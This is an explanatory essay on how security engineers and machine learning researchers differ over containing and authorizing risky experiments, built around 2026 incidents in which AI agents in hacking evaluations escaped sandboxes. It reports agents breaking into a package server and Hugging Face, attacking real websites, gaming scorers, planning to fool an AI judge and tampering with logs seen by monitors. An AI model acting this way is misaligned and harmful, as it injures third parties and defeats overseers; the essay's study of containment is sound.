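# How security engineers and machine learning researchers disagree about risky experiments

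## Two research communities and their idea of a risky experiment

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, each disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or companies outside the test. Most of the models were doing hacking exercises meant to show how much damage a model could do. Security professionals replied that the testers had ignored old rules. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) described the best-known case as an operational failure rather than a discovery about AI.

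Security engineers work to keep computer systems trustworthy when someone is trying to subvert them. Machine learning researchers build programs that learn from data, including the large language models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. People in both fields run experiments that could hurt strangers, but they have inherited different ideas about what experimenters owe those strangers: how tightly to contain the experiment, whose permission to get, whether to test on a system in real use, and whom to tell afterwards.

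### Security engineering and its adversary

The security community includes people who defend systems, people who attack them with permission and people who study them, along with their conferences, employers and codes of practice. Its members assume they face an intelligent adversary. An engineer designing a login page can't work from averages, as one designing a bridge for wind can, because an attacker will look for cases the designer forgot and needs only one.

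In the forum post *Security Mindset*, a practitioner drawing on two decades of software failures describes a rule for making developers think this way. For every "user story" (a short description of something a customer should be able to do), the team had to write at least three "abuser stories", such as someone ordering more items than the computer can count, or paying minus $100 and asking for a refund. The writer found it hard to instill the habit in most software engineers and instead looked for one or two "champions" who had it. So the divide separates security engineers from many ordinary programmers as well as from machine learning researchers.

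Many of the field's other rules came out of accidents. In November 1988, in something like an experiment, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He had apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it multiplied far faster than planned and disabled thousands of machines. Within weeks the US defense research agency, DARPA, was funding an emergency coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, and in 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

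A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. Technology firms have isolated their sandboxes "for a generation", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), so that a malware sample or an unfinished app can't damage other systems. But according to Horatau, security people have been running into sandbox failures for more than 30 years. Designers of modern web browsers therefore assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, and they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the harm.

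### Machine learning and its benchmarks

Machine learning researchers had less to fear from their own experiments. For most of the field's history, a run that went wrong produced a poor result and wasted some electricity. The exceptions mostly involved the people whose data the researchers used. The field badly needed a way to tell whether one method beat another, and it found one in the benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a common score. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network from a Toronto team got about 15 percent of the images wrong, compared with about 26 percent for the next best entry. That gap did more to convert the field to neural networks than years of argument had.

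Machine learning researchers also came to share their work openly. In 2001, forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned over its restrictions on access and backed a new journal that anyone could read free online. Researchers now routinely post papers before review, often with the code, and others build on them within days. These practices are good for science because shared tests make it harder for researchers to overstate their results, and open code lets outsiders find mistakes.

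The same habits shaped how AI companies began testing for hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started in February 2025 with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges, and added other benchmarks as they appeared. By July 2026, when it searched for accidents, it had 141,006 runs to check. The named people who carry out a security consultancy's attack on a client's network can generally say what they did, but nobody could do that from memory for so many runs. Anthropic used AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic (2026) reported after it had announced the first three.

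Few people seem to have considered such tests dangerous. In the Harvard Gazette interview *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens recalls that as late as 2025 some people dismissed work on stronger sandboxes for AI as guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality". He does not say which field they came from.

### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do. AI companies run these evaluations before releasing a model, partly to decide what protections it will need. AISI runs them to find risks before the public does.

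The tester begins by writing a task into a prompt, together with whatever the model needs to know about its surroundings. OpenAI's models, for instance, were working through a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026), it measures how good a model is at turning vulnerabilities (flaws in software) into exploits (working attacks that use those flaws).

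The next part of the setup is the sandbox, usually one or more virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one. For a hacking test, it may hold an imitation of a whole company network, known as a cyber range. In 2026, testers differed in how completely they isolated their sandboxes. The strictest option is an air gap, which means the system has no network connection to the outside world. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, experts who spoke to Alspach thought the models with the strongest hacking skills might now need one. OpenAI (2026) called its environment "highly isolated", but left one opening, an internal server through which the models could install software packages. The models got out through that server using a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists.

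AISI deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet because, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), a capable human attacker would have it too. AISI also maintains that no agent escaped the sandbox, since the virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other internal systems. This use of "sandbox" is consistent but narrow. Someone who handles malware for a living would expect a sandbox to protect outside systems as well as internal ones.

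Inside, the model works as an agent. It writes a command, and a surrounding program (the harness) runs it and returns the output. The model then reads the output and writes the next command, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Its tools are typically a command line and a programming language, and perhaps a way to download more software.

When the model submits an answer, a scorer checks it. The scorer is usually a small program that makes a narrow check, such as comparing the answer with the correct one or seeing whether an attack ran. Automatic scoring lets a tester run thousands of attempts and compare models fairly, but it also means that how the model got its answer hardly affects the result. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test solutions, and a scorer that only compares answers can't penalize that.

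The testers switch off the model's safeguards, which is the step that puzzles outsiders most. The public normally uses a model with classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. With the filters on, the testers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the skill or that a filter blocked its answer. A criminal who gets around the filters will have the unfiltered model, so that is the one worth measuring. AISI describes testing without safeguards as "common practice in frontier AI evaluations", and nobody in the dispute seems to doubt that.

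"Safeguards off" meant different things at the two companies. Anthropic removed its classifiers and its usual monitoring for misuse but left the model's safety training in place. OpenAI ran without its production classifiers and also used models with reduced "cyber refusals", which would turn down fewer hacking requests. According to Anthropic, the missing safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and leaving them off is safe only if the tester has contained the evaluation properly.

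### Capture the flag in an imaginary bakery

Many hacking evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target system. Machine learning researchers borrowed the format from the security community. Teams at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, have played it since 1996.

Suppose a tester invents a firm called Plumtree Bakery and builds two machines for it, a staff laptop and an office server. The tester leaves a file on the server containing one line, "rye-caraway-88". The player gets control of the laptop and is told only to find the flag on the server.

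The player scans the small network and finds a web page where staff enter flour orders. The page passes any input directly to a database, so the player enters a fragment of a database command instead of an order, a trick called SQL injection. The database returns the table of staff passwords, one of which opens the server. The player reads the line and submits it, and the scorer confirms that it matches and awards a point.

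The tester in this example never set a limit on where the player could look. This rarely matters with human players, because contest organizers publish rules and contestants know that the café across the street isn't part of the game. An AI player has only its prompt and whatever network it can reach. Anthropic's prompts described the setting as a simulation with no internet access and also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The machines had internet access by mistake, and in one exercise the fictional company shared its name with a real website. If there were a real Plumtree Bakery whose order form had the same flaw, the same trick would work there.

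### Red teaming, safety and security

People from the two fields also use the same words for different things, which makes it easy for them to agree by accident.

"Red teaming" began as a military term for playing the enemy. In security, it means a simulated attack authorized by the party entitled to permit it. The client and the attackers agree on a scope, a written list of the targets and actions that are allowed and forbidden. The attackers then try to get in much as a real intruder would, deceiving employees if the scope allows it. In machine learning, the phrase often means adversarial prompting, which is writing messages designed to make a model misbehave, such as by explaining how to make a poison. Testers usually attack a model owned by their employer or client, so a third party's permission rarely comes up. The Frontier Red Team, the Anthropic group that published the company's incident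 review, runs hacking evaluations that don't quite fit either meaning, because the model does the attacking and the victim is supposed to be imaginary.

People disagree about where the border between "safety" and "security" lies. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) draws it by intention, assigning unintentional risks, such as system flaws and alignment problems (failures to make a model act as people want), to safety, and deliberate attacks and misuse to security. The software blogger Alderson draws it by what counts as a repair. For Alderson, safety is about whether a model will decline to do bad things, and its methods, classifiers and training, work most of the time, whereas a security fix has to work every time. Alderson points out that nobody would call SQL injection fixed if the fix worked in only 99.99 percent of cases.

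Alderson's main example is a post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, which claimed that the company had "largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice". (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read.) According to the chart attached to the post, attackers given 15 tries still succeeded against the best model 2 percent of the time. If the tries are independent, which they probably aren't quite, about one in 740 succeeds, and an attacker has an even chance of getting through after roughly 515, close to Alderson's own rough figure of 500. Two percent is an excellent benchmark result, but a defender whose attacker can automate the tries can expect a breach the same afternoon.

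These borders affect whose problem it is when something goes wrong. When a model gets out of a test with no human attacker involved, the incident looks like a safety matter if the criterion is intention. If the criterion is whether a control held, the leaky network makes it a security matter, whatever the model was doing. Anthropic leaned toward the second reading of its own incidents and judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

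### Overlap, and what counts as a norm

Many people and firms belong to both communities. Irregular is a testing company whose misconfigured environments let Anthropic's models, and one of Meta's, onto the internet, according to Maundrill (2026) in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. It is now working on new standards with others in the cybersecurity industry. Mickens's research group designs hardware and software to make sandbox escapes harder. OpenAI also had security engineers who had thought about the problem. The Stack reported that two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI engineer gave a public presentation on the company's precautions against almost exactly that kind of escape.

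Security specialists also disagree among themselves. Alspach's experts lean toward the air gap, but Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Insurance Journal that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, because otherwise a test won't show what they can do. "The security view" is shorthand for what most of the field would defend.

A norm here means a rule that people are criticized for breaking, whether or not it is law. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in Britain and the United States. Leaving a package server within reach of a sandbox is not a crime, but it does break a norm. It drew scorn from Egon Rinderer of the software company NinjaOne, who said in Cyber Daily's *The Industry reacts to… OpenAI’s agent hacking ‘accidentally’ hacking Hugging Face* (2026) that building such a sandbox properly has "been solved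 for decades". AISI's remark about common practice also appeals to a norm, but one held by a different group, the people who evaluate models.

This kind of criticism deserves some skepticism. Several of the executives Cyber Daily gathered sell security products, and one recommended his own company's. All of them spoke after the failure, when the weak point was easy to see. Alderson's claim that "every infosec person I know" would have rejected OpenAI's sandbox design also came after the failure, and it covers only Alderson's acquaintances. Agreement from the organizations being criticized is better evidence of a norm. Anthropic now writes that evaluation environments increasingly need to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in, and AISI says that its staff will have to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

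## Containment: what must be kept inside, and how surely

Containment is a limit on what a running program can do outside a boundary the experimenter sets. Something other than the program has to enforce the limit. To describe containment fully, an experimenter names the boundary (such as one machine or one test network), the effects that may not cross it, and the mechanism that stops them.

People often confuse containment with access control, which determines who may use which resource. An incident at OpenAI in May 2026 illustrates the difference. The company's agents shared a valid credential for its internal package server because they needed to install software. On May 12 one of them used the server to leave a note asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents found notes of this kind and began adding their own. OpenAI found that they did this "without exploiting a vulnerability".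 The access rules worked as written, but containment had already failed, because OpenAI had intended each agent to run in isolation.

A model's own restraint can't count as containment. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents 898 hacking tasks, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 declined 36 on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 declined 23. Such refusals prevent harm, and training can make them more frequent, but they depend on the program inside the boundary, and the tester is usually trying to learn how that program behaves when pushed.

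### A farm for live malware

Security researchers have long run hostile programs on purpose, because they usually have to run a new piece of malware to learn what it does. Much malware needs the internet to do anything interesting. The standard example is the bot, a program that makes an infected computer follow commands from a criminal's server, often to send spam. A bot with an unrestricted connection spams and attacks strangers, but one with no connection can't fetch its commands and does very little.

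In *GQ* (2011), Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues described a containment method they had developed over six years of running a "farm" of deliberately infected machines. They started each new malware sample from default deny, meaning that none of its traffic reached the outside world. Everything the sample sent went instead to a sink server, a decoy that accepts any connection and never gives a meaningful answer. By watching what the sample tried to send, the researchers could generally tell requests for orders from attacks. They then let out only the requests for orders, as narrowly as they could. Because a bot can use the web both to fetch orders and to attack websites, they might permit only web requests whose addresses followed one pattern. They reran the sample and adjusted the rules until only the requests for orders reached the internet.

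The farm enforced these rules at a gateway between the infected machines and everything else. For each new connection, the gateway consulted a separate containment server, which held a written policy for each machine. The policy could let the connection through, slow it down, drop it, redirect it (to a decoy, for instance) or alter its contents. One activity report printed in the paper covers a spam bot called Grum. The gateway let 682 connections through to the bot's controllers and diverted 144,997 mail connections to a decoy, so about one connection in 214 left the farm. The decoy mail server accepted some 93,000 messages without delivering them.

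Kreibich and colleagues also gave every infected machine its own virtual network, so that two samples could communicate only if the policy allowed it. Automatic triggers could shut a machine down or reset it without waiting for a person, for instance if it sent too many connection requests to one recipient in a minute. They acknowledged that they had no way to verify that a policy did what they intended, and that they, like other researchers of the time, assumed malware could not break out of its virtual machine.

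In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (2012), Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues reviewed 36 papers, published from 2006 to 2011, whose authors had run malware. Their safety rule was that researchers should deploy a containment policy and describe it. At a minimum, the policy should redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, and suppress floods of traffic meant to knock a website offline. Of the 28 papers to which the rule applied, 71 percent left it unclear whether the researchers had contained anything, and only 21 percent clearly met the rule. Among papers from the most prestigious conferences, 27 percent clearly met it.

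Researchers may have contained their malware even if their paper doesn't say so. The two sets of complaints also aren't independent, because Christian Kreibich and Vern Paxson worked on both studies. Still, the researchers were criticizing their own field, and Rossow and colleagues included their own work among the papers they faulted. Kreibich and colleagues also report that the operators of Botlab, a system for studying spam, stopped analyzing new samples. The operators had decided that even a harmless-looking message to a botnet might make other infected machines send harmful traffic.

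Egon Rinderer's claim that the industry solved this problem decades ago is therefore about half right. The method was in print by 2011, but many published researchers gave no sign of using it. Rossow and colleagues advised researchers to consider giving malware internet access because it makes experiments much more realistic, so the method was not an air gap. Three quarters of the papers they reviewed had given malware this access.

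### The package server

Each ExploitGym task gives the agent real software with a known flaw that its makers have since fixed, and an input that triggers the flaw. The agent proves that its attack works by retrieving a flag. OpenAI ran the benchmark in containers, which are isolated environments lighter than a full virtual machine, and gave them no direct internet access. The containers could reach a package server running JFrog's Artifactory, which could fetch things from the internet on an agent's behalf.

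The trouble began on May 8, well before July, when an agent in a training run couldn't open the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task. It tried to make the package server reach the internet for it, and failed. Other agents had succeeded by May 26. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym found a new flaw in the server and gave themselves administrator rights.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. It continued until July 4, when the volume of agent activity knocked the server offline. Responders did not discover that someone had taken administrator control until they investigated the outage. They rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the functions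 that the agents had abused and reported the flaw to JFrog. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

At 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached the public internet again through the rebuilt package server, where the agents had found a different zero-day. By that evening the agents also had a new message board. On July 9 two agents independently took control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of them from connecting to the internet, but it got out through the package server instead. The same day, agents took over a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed, and later used it as a base for the attack.

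On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Early on July 11, agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, whose servers leaked some of their passwords and keys while processing it. By that afternoon the agents were running commands on those servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own tests until July 20.

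METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the participants. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the intruders. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

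OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and only a small minority were on the board, at most 6 percent if "tens of thousands" means 20,000 or more. But according to METR, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 percent of them took part, some perhaps only briefly. Their instructions were to use only the assigned vulnerability, and they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

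### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but researchers at METR and Redwood think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Their argument is that, within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right answer to any task. But the agents had also read the benchmark's paper, which describes a second AI model that reads the record of each attempt and rejects any flag obtained by the wrong route. They wrongly assumed that OpenAI ran the same check. According to METR, the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the second model, and they went into Hugging Face for clues about it.

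METR's account fits the events of July better, since an agent that can already produce the answer has little reason to steal it. But that doesn't settle the matter for all 700 agents. OpenAI's investigation also covers May and June, when agents were searching for missing files, and in July they did take private benchmark data from Hugging Face. METR's evidence also has a weakness, because the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents.

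On either account the agents were reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. The difference still matters for containment, because a tester who thinks agents are looking for the answers will lock up the answers. If METR is right, that wouldn't have been enough, because the agents already had the answers and were drawn out of the test environment by a published description of how someone might grade the test.

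Both investigations found that the search began with ExploitGym tasks that are probably impossible, because the assigned flaw can't produce the attack that the task demands. OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agent that started the main board had spent seven hours concluding that its task couldn't be done, and it asked for ideas in its first message.

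### What the benchmark's authors had already seen

Wang and colleagues published ExploitGym in May 2026, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their scoring, a captured flag showed that the agent had run unauthorized code, and an AI judge then checked whether it had used the flaw it was given. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them by a different route. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, 69 of them by a different route. In these cases the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw near the assigned one. More rarely, it abandoned the assigned flaw as unusable and looked for an entirely new way in.

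All these agents were still attacking the software that the testers had given them to attack, so none of this was a sandbox escape. Wang and colleagues reasonably treated it as "an important capability signal". But it also resembles what happened in July, when agents again concluded that the permitted route was closed and searched their surroundings for another. The paper's ethics statement covers people misusing AI for hacking and how the researchers would report any new flaws, but not the possibility of an agent attacking the systems that run the test.

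The benchmark's Linux tasks are more directly relevant to containment. The agent starts as a restricted process in a sandbox, inside a virtual machine. To get the flag, it has to escape the sandbox by taking over the kernel, the core of the operating system. GPT-5.5 did this in 22 of 193 tasks, and eight of its attacks still worked when the researchers turned on the standard defenses. An ordinary container depends on the kernel to keep its contents in, so readers of the paper in May had a rough measurement of how well a model could break that kind of barrier, at least when given a known flaw to start from.

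Wang and colleagues normally stopped each attempt after two hours. When they let Mythos Preview run for six hours, it was still solving new tasks near the end. OpenAI gave some of its agents enough budget to run for days, and later found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to end up on the message board. The ExploitGym paper gave no hint of the board or of agents pooling what they found.

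### Security failure or alignment failure

The critics first argue that nobody in the field should have been surprised. Horizon3.ai, Armadin and XBOW, three security firms that use AI to attack systems with their owners' permission, have said that such breakouts were already familiar. These firms have a commercial reason to sound unsurprised, though they also have more practice with hacking agents than most people. Their experience doesn't show what OpenAI knew, but OpenAI's own timeline shows that by July 7, when it restarted the evaluations, its staff knew that agents running this benchmark had broken into this server less than two weeks before.

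The critics also say that an air gap was the obvious standard. The malware researchers' practice shows that this is wrong as a general rule for dangerous experiments, since a bot needs to reach its controller. The argument is much more persuasive for ExploitGym. The software that an ExploitGym agent attacks sits in a nearby container, and the agent is given that software along with its source code and the triggering input. The agents mostly needed outside access to get extra software, and OpenAI could probably have copied a fixed set of packages into the sandbox beforehand. The air gap that the security engineers preferred would have made the experiment only a little less convenient, and perhaps lowered scores by a few points on tasks where an agent would have used an unusual tool.

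An air gap protects outsiders but does little to keep the test valid. Agents behind one could still have passed notes through a shared server or attacked the rest of OpenAI's test cluster. Agents did something close to this on July 19, when they took administrator control of part of the company's research infrastructure.

OpenAI's defenders answer that nobody could have patched the flaw because it was a zero-day. That is true, but containment should not have depended on patching. A security engineer would have asked what would happen when the package server failed, whatever the flaw. The agents could reach the server and the server could reach the internet, so any serious flaw in the server might give the agents a route to the internet. OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6 dealt with the flaw the agents had used but left this arrangement in place, and another zero-day opened the same route within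 about a day of the restart.

Critics will find it harder to answer the argument that better security alone won't hold stronger models, and there is real evidence for it. Between June 26 and July 13, the agents found at least four previously unknown vulnerabilities in one commercial product, JFrog's Artifactory. JFrog can't be expected to fix its software at that pace, and Artifactory is probably not unusually vulnerable. The July 9 agents also escaped from their containers into the virtual machine that held them, one step short of breaking the assumption that Kreibich and colleagues had made about malware. If every barrier is ordinary software, testers should now expect a strong model to find a hole in some of them.

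People who draw this conclusion tend to see the incident as an alignment failure, and OpenAI itself calls the agents' behavior misaligned. Its investigators found that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the setup, copied the original and received a reward. This sort of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use.

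That is a large effect, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It still falls short of containment, because a hundredfold reduction, crudely applied, would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and seven could have been enough. According to METR, a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and devised the first successful attack on the company's servers, and the others copied the attack.

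The incident was both a security failure and an alignment failure. A better-behaved model would probably have stayed in the leaky sandbox, and a tighter sandbox would have held this model, or at least kept it away from Hugging Face. The alignment failure is easier to excuse, because nobody knows how to guarantee a model's good behavior, whereas OpenAI already had the knowledge and tools to stop the run on June 27 or disconnect the server on July 6. A containment plan for a test with the safeguards off can't rely on the model's restraint, so the critics have the stronger argument about July 2026. Their opponents may well be right about later models, in which case testers will need both better-behaved models and sandboxes with fewer connections.

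### Which layers an engineer would have expected

Security engineers rarely expect one barrier to hold, so they use several and try to keep them from all failing for the same reason. Suppose an agent gets past each of two barriers once in a hundred tries. If the barriers are independent, it gets past both once in 10,000 tries, and a tester who runs 20,000 agents should expect two escapes. If the same flaw in a package server defeats both barriers, any agent that gets past one gets past the other, and the tester should expect 200. If the agents share a message board, the first one to escape may post its method for the others to use.

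OpenAI's barriers were containers, a virtual machine around them, network controls and monitoring. But the package server was on the permitted side of the network controls, so an agent that took over the server no longer had to defeat the controls. An engineer would have looked for such an indirect route in advance. In 2011, Kreibich and colleagues worried that a bot might misuse the channel they had to leave open, so they restricted it to requests of one pattern.

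The same engineer would have expected OpenAI to separate the runs. In the GQ farm, two infected machines could exchange traffic only if a policy allowed it. OpenAI's agents all shared one server, which they could read from and write to, and until July they all shared one credential. Separate credentials and read-only access are routine precautions against an intruder who gets into one machine and wants to reach the next, so an engineer could have objected to this setup without foreseeing a society of agents. These precautions also make it much easier to tell afterwards which agent did what.

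Another old rule is to monitor an experiment from a position it can't reach. Rossow and colleagues told malware researchers to watch a sample with higher privileges than the sample itself had, because some malware tampers with the tools that record its behavior. Several OpenAI agents tampered with records in a similar way. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, METR found that an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. All the examples it found were small trials. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record.

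It is less clear that an engineer would have demanded protection against a break-out from the virtual machine. Kreibich and colleagues didn't, and although browser designers do plan for a broken sandbox, they are defending billions of people against well-funded attackers. No one would have planned for hundreds of agents dividing up the work of an attack, either. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, and a plan drawn up in the spring could reasonably have left it out.

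Machine learning offers one useful layer of containment, in which a second model reads, in real time, the reasoning that models write out before they act. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Malware researchers never had anything like this, since bots don't write out their reasoning.

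An alert is useful only if the experiment is then stopped. The GQ farm could shut down a misbehaving machine automatically, and Botlab's operators gave up part of their research when they could no longer be sure of containing it. On June 27, OpenAI's monitoring worked and the responders identified the right evaluation and server, but the run continued for another week.

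## Authorization: whose permission an experiment needs

Authorization is permission to access a system from whoever is entitled to give it, usually the owner. It is rarely an issue while a sandbox holds, because the testers control everything the model can reach. Once a model gets out, it can reach machines whose owners don't know about the test and so haven't given permission.

Neither a tester's instruction to a model, such as to find a flag, nor the model's own belief about what it may do authorizes anyone to access a third party's computer. Testers can't give a model permission they don't have themselves, and a model can be sure it has permission and still be wrong.

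### How a penetration tester gets permission

A penetration test is a simulated attack that a client orders on its own systems. The same work would be a crime without the client's permission, so the testers get that permission in writing first. The contract identifies the client and the job, and the scope typically lists targets by network address, domain name or building. The rules of engagement set the testers' hours, which techniques they may use, whether they may lie to employees, and when they have to stop. The US standards agency NIST explained in a 2008 guide that such rules let a team carry out the listed activities without asking again each time. The team has to make a new request for anything else.

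The client and the testers also each name an emergency contact who can be reached by phone at any hour. The client's contact can assure a worried administrator that the attack is a test, or tell the testers to stop. Testers who enter buildings carry a signed letter with these phone numbers on it. They call the letter a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

A careful tester also checks that the client has the right to give permission. The client's website may run on a hosting company's machines, and its payroll system may belong to a supplier. One mistyped digit in a network address can put a stranger's computer on the target list, so testers confirm who owns each address before the first scan. If they later find a way into a system that isn't on the list, they write it down and ask for permission before using it. They lose little by stopping, because the client is paying for a report and the open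 route goes in it, whereas a capture-the-flag player who stopped there would score nothing.

### The Dallas County courthouse

Shortly after midnight on September 11, 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm in the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa. They worked for Coalfire, a security company that Iowa's state court administrators had hired to test the courts' defenses. The two men waited for the sheriff's deputies and showed them a letter authorizing the test. The deputies phoned the state officials named in it, confirmed the job and seemed satisfied. Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had both men arrested. In his view, the courthouse belonged to the county, and the state had no power to let anyone break into it.

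DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail on felony burglary charges before posting bail of $50,000 each. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them in January 2020. Six years later the county paid $600,000 to settle the men's lawsuit.

The paperwork was inconsistent about working at night, and the court administrators said afterwards that they had not intended or expected a forced entry. But a clearer contract would not have satisfied the sheriff, because he objected to who had signed it. The testers had their client's instruction and honestly believed they were allowed to be there. Whether they had authorization depended on whether a state court that uses a county's building can consent to a break-in there, and no judge decided that question because the case ended in a settlement. Coalfire could have avoided the problem by getting a county official's signature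 as well.

### Seven runs at Irregular

Anthropic began looking for accidents and stopped all its hacking evaluations on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which took place in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In August it found a fourth incident, a single run from January 2026. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

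All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, and each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Contrary to their prompts, the models had internet access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. In four runs it failed, looked for anything else connected with the company, and found a live website with almost the same name. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it did this after about 1,800 actions against the proper target. The model downloaded the site's user list, read private data and deleted a user's account. In all four runs the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the site was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

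Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise telling employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It published a malicious package under that name, after spending most of the run getting a PyPI account. The account required an email address, which required a phone number, which the model tried to find money to pay for. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that uploading to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it was using was fake.

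The third model, an unreleased Anthropic research model, lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognized that the company was real. In July Anthropic cautiously took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But when researchers later replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of the replays.

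In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own exercise by giving the target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it, and it tried seven more times. It then got into an outsider's machine, used a password from a file there to become administrator, and read one person's personal information. Its reasoning contained no mention of authorization.

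Anthropic's July report largely attributed the first three incidents to the models' beliefs. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" based on what the models wrote. It now describes the models' reasoning as biased toward continuing, and the attacks as reckless.

Meta and OpenAI had similar trouble in Irregular's environments. Meta said in a statement that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (quoted in Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited sources who said it had also changed the victim's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Irregular had notified it on July 29 of an incident involving OpenAI models. One of them had attacked a real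 website with the same name as the fictional target, then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

These disclosures are weaker evidence of a general problem than the number of companies named suggests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces them to one evaluation scenario, whose invented company name matched a little-known real domain, so models from several labs reached the same domain. That explanation fits Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 and the research model, which were in different scenarios and attacked different victims.

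In an August 7 letter to Meta's chief executive, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised concerns about how the company authorizes reduced safeguards for a test. Those concerns are reasonable, but they are about internal approval. Meta can decide to switch off its own filters, but no one there could have approved the attack on the other company.

### Three kinds of permission in one attack

The Opus 4.7 incident shows how far apart the owner's permission, the tester's instruction and the model's belief can be.

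The owner of the real website gave no permission and didn't know about the test. Irregular found that the site lacked several common security practices, but that doesn't amount to consent. Coalfire's client at least ran a court inside the building, whereas Irregular and Anthropic had no connection with the website's owner beyond a coincidence of names.

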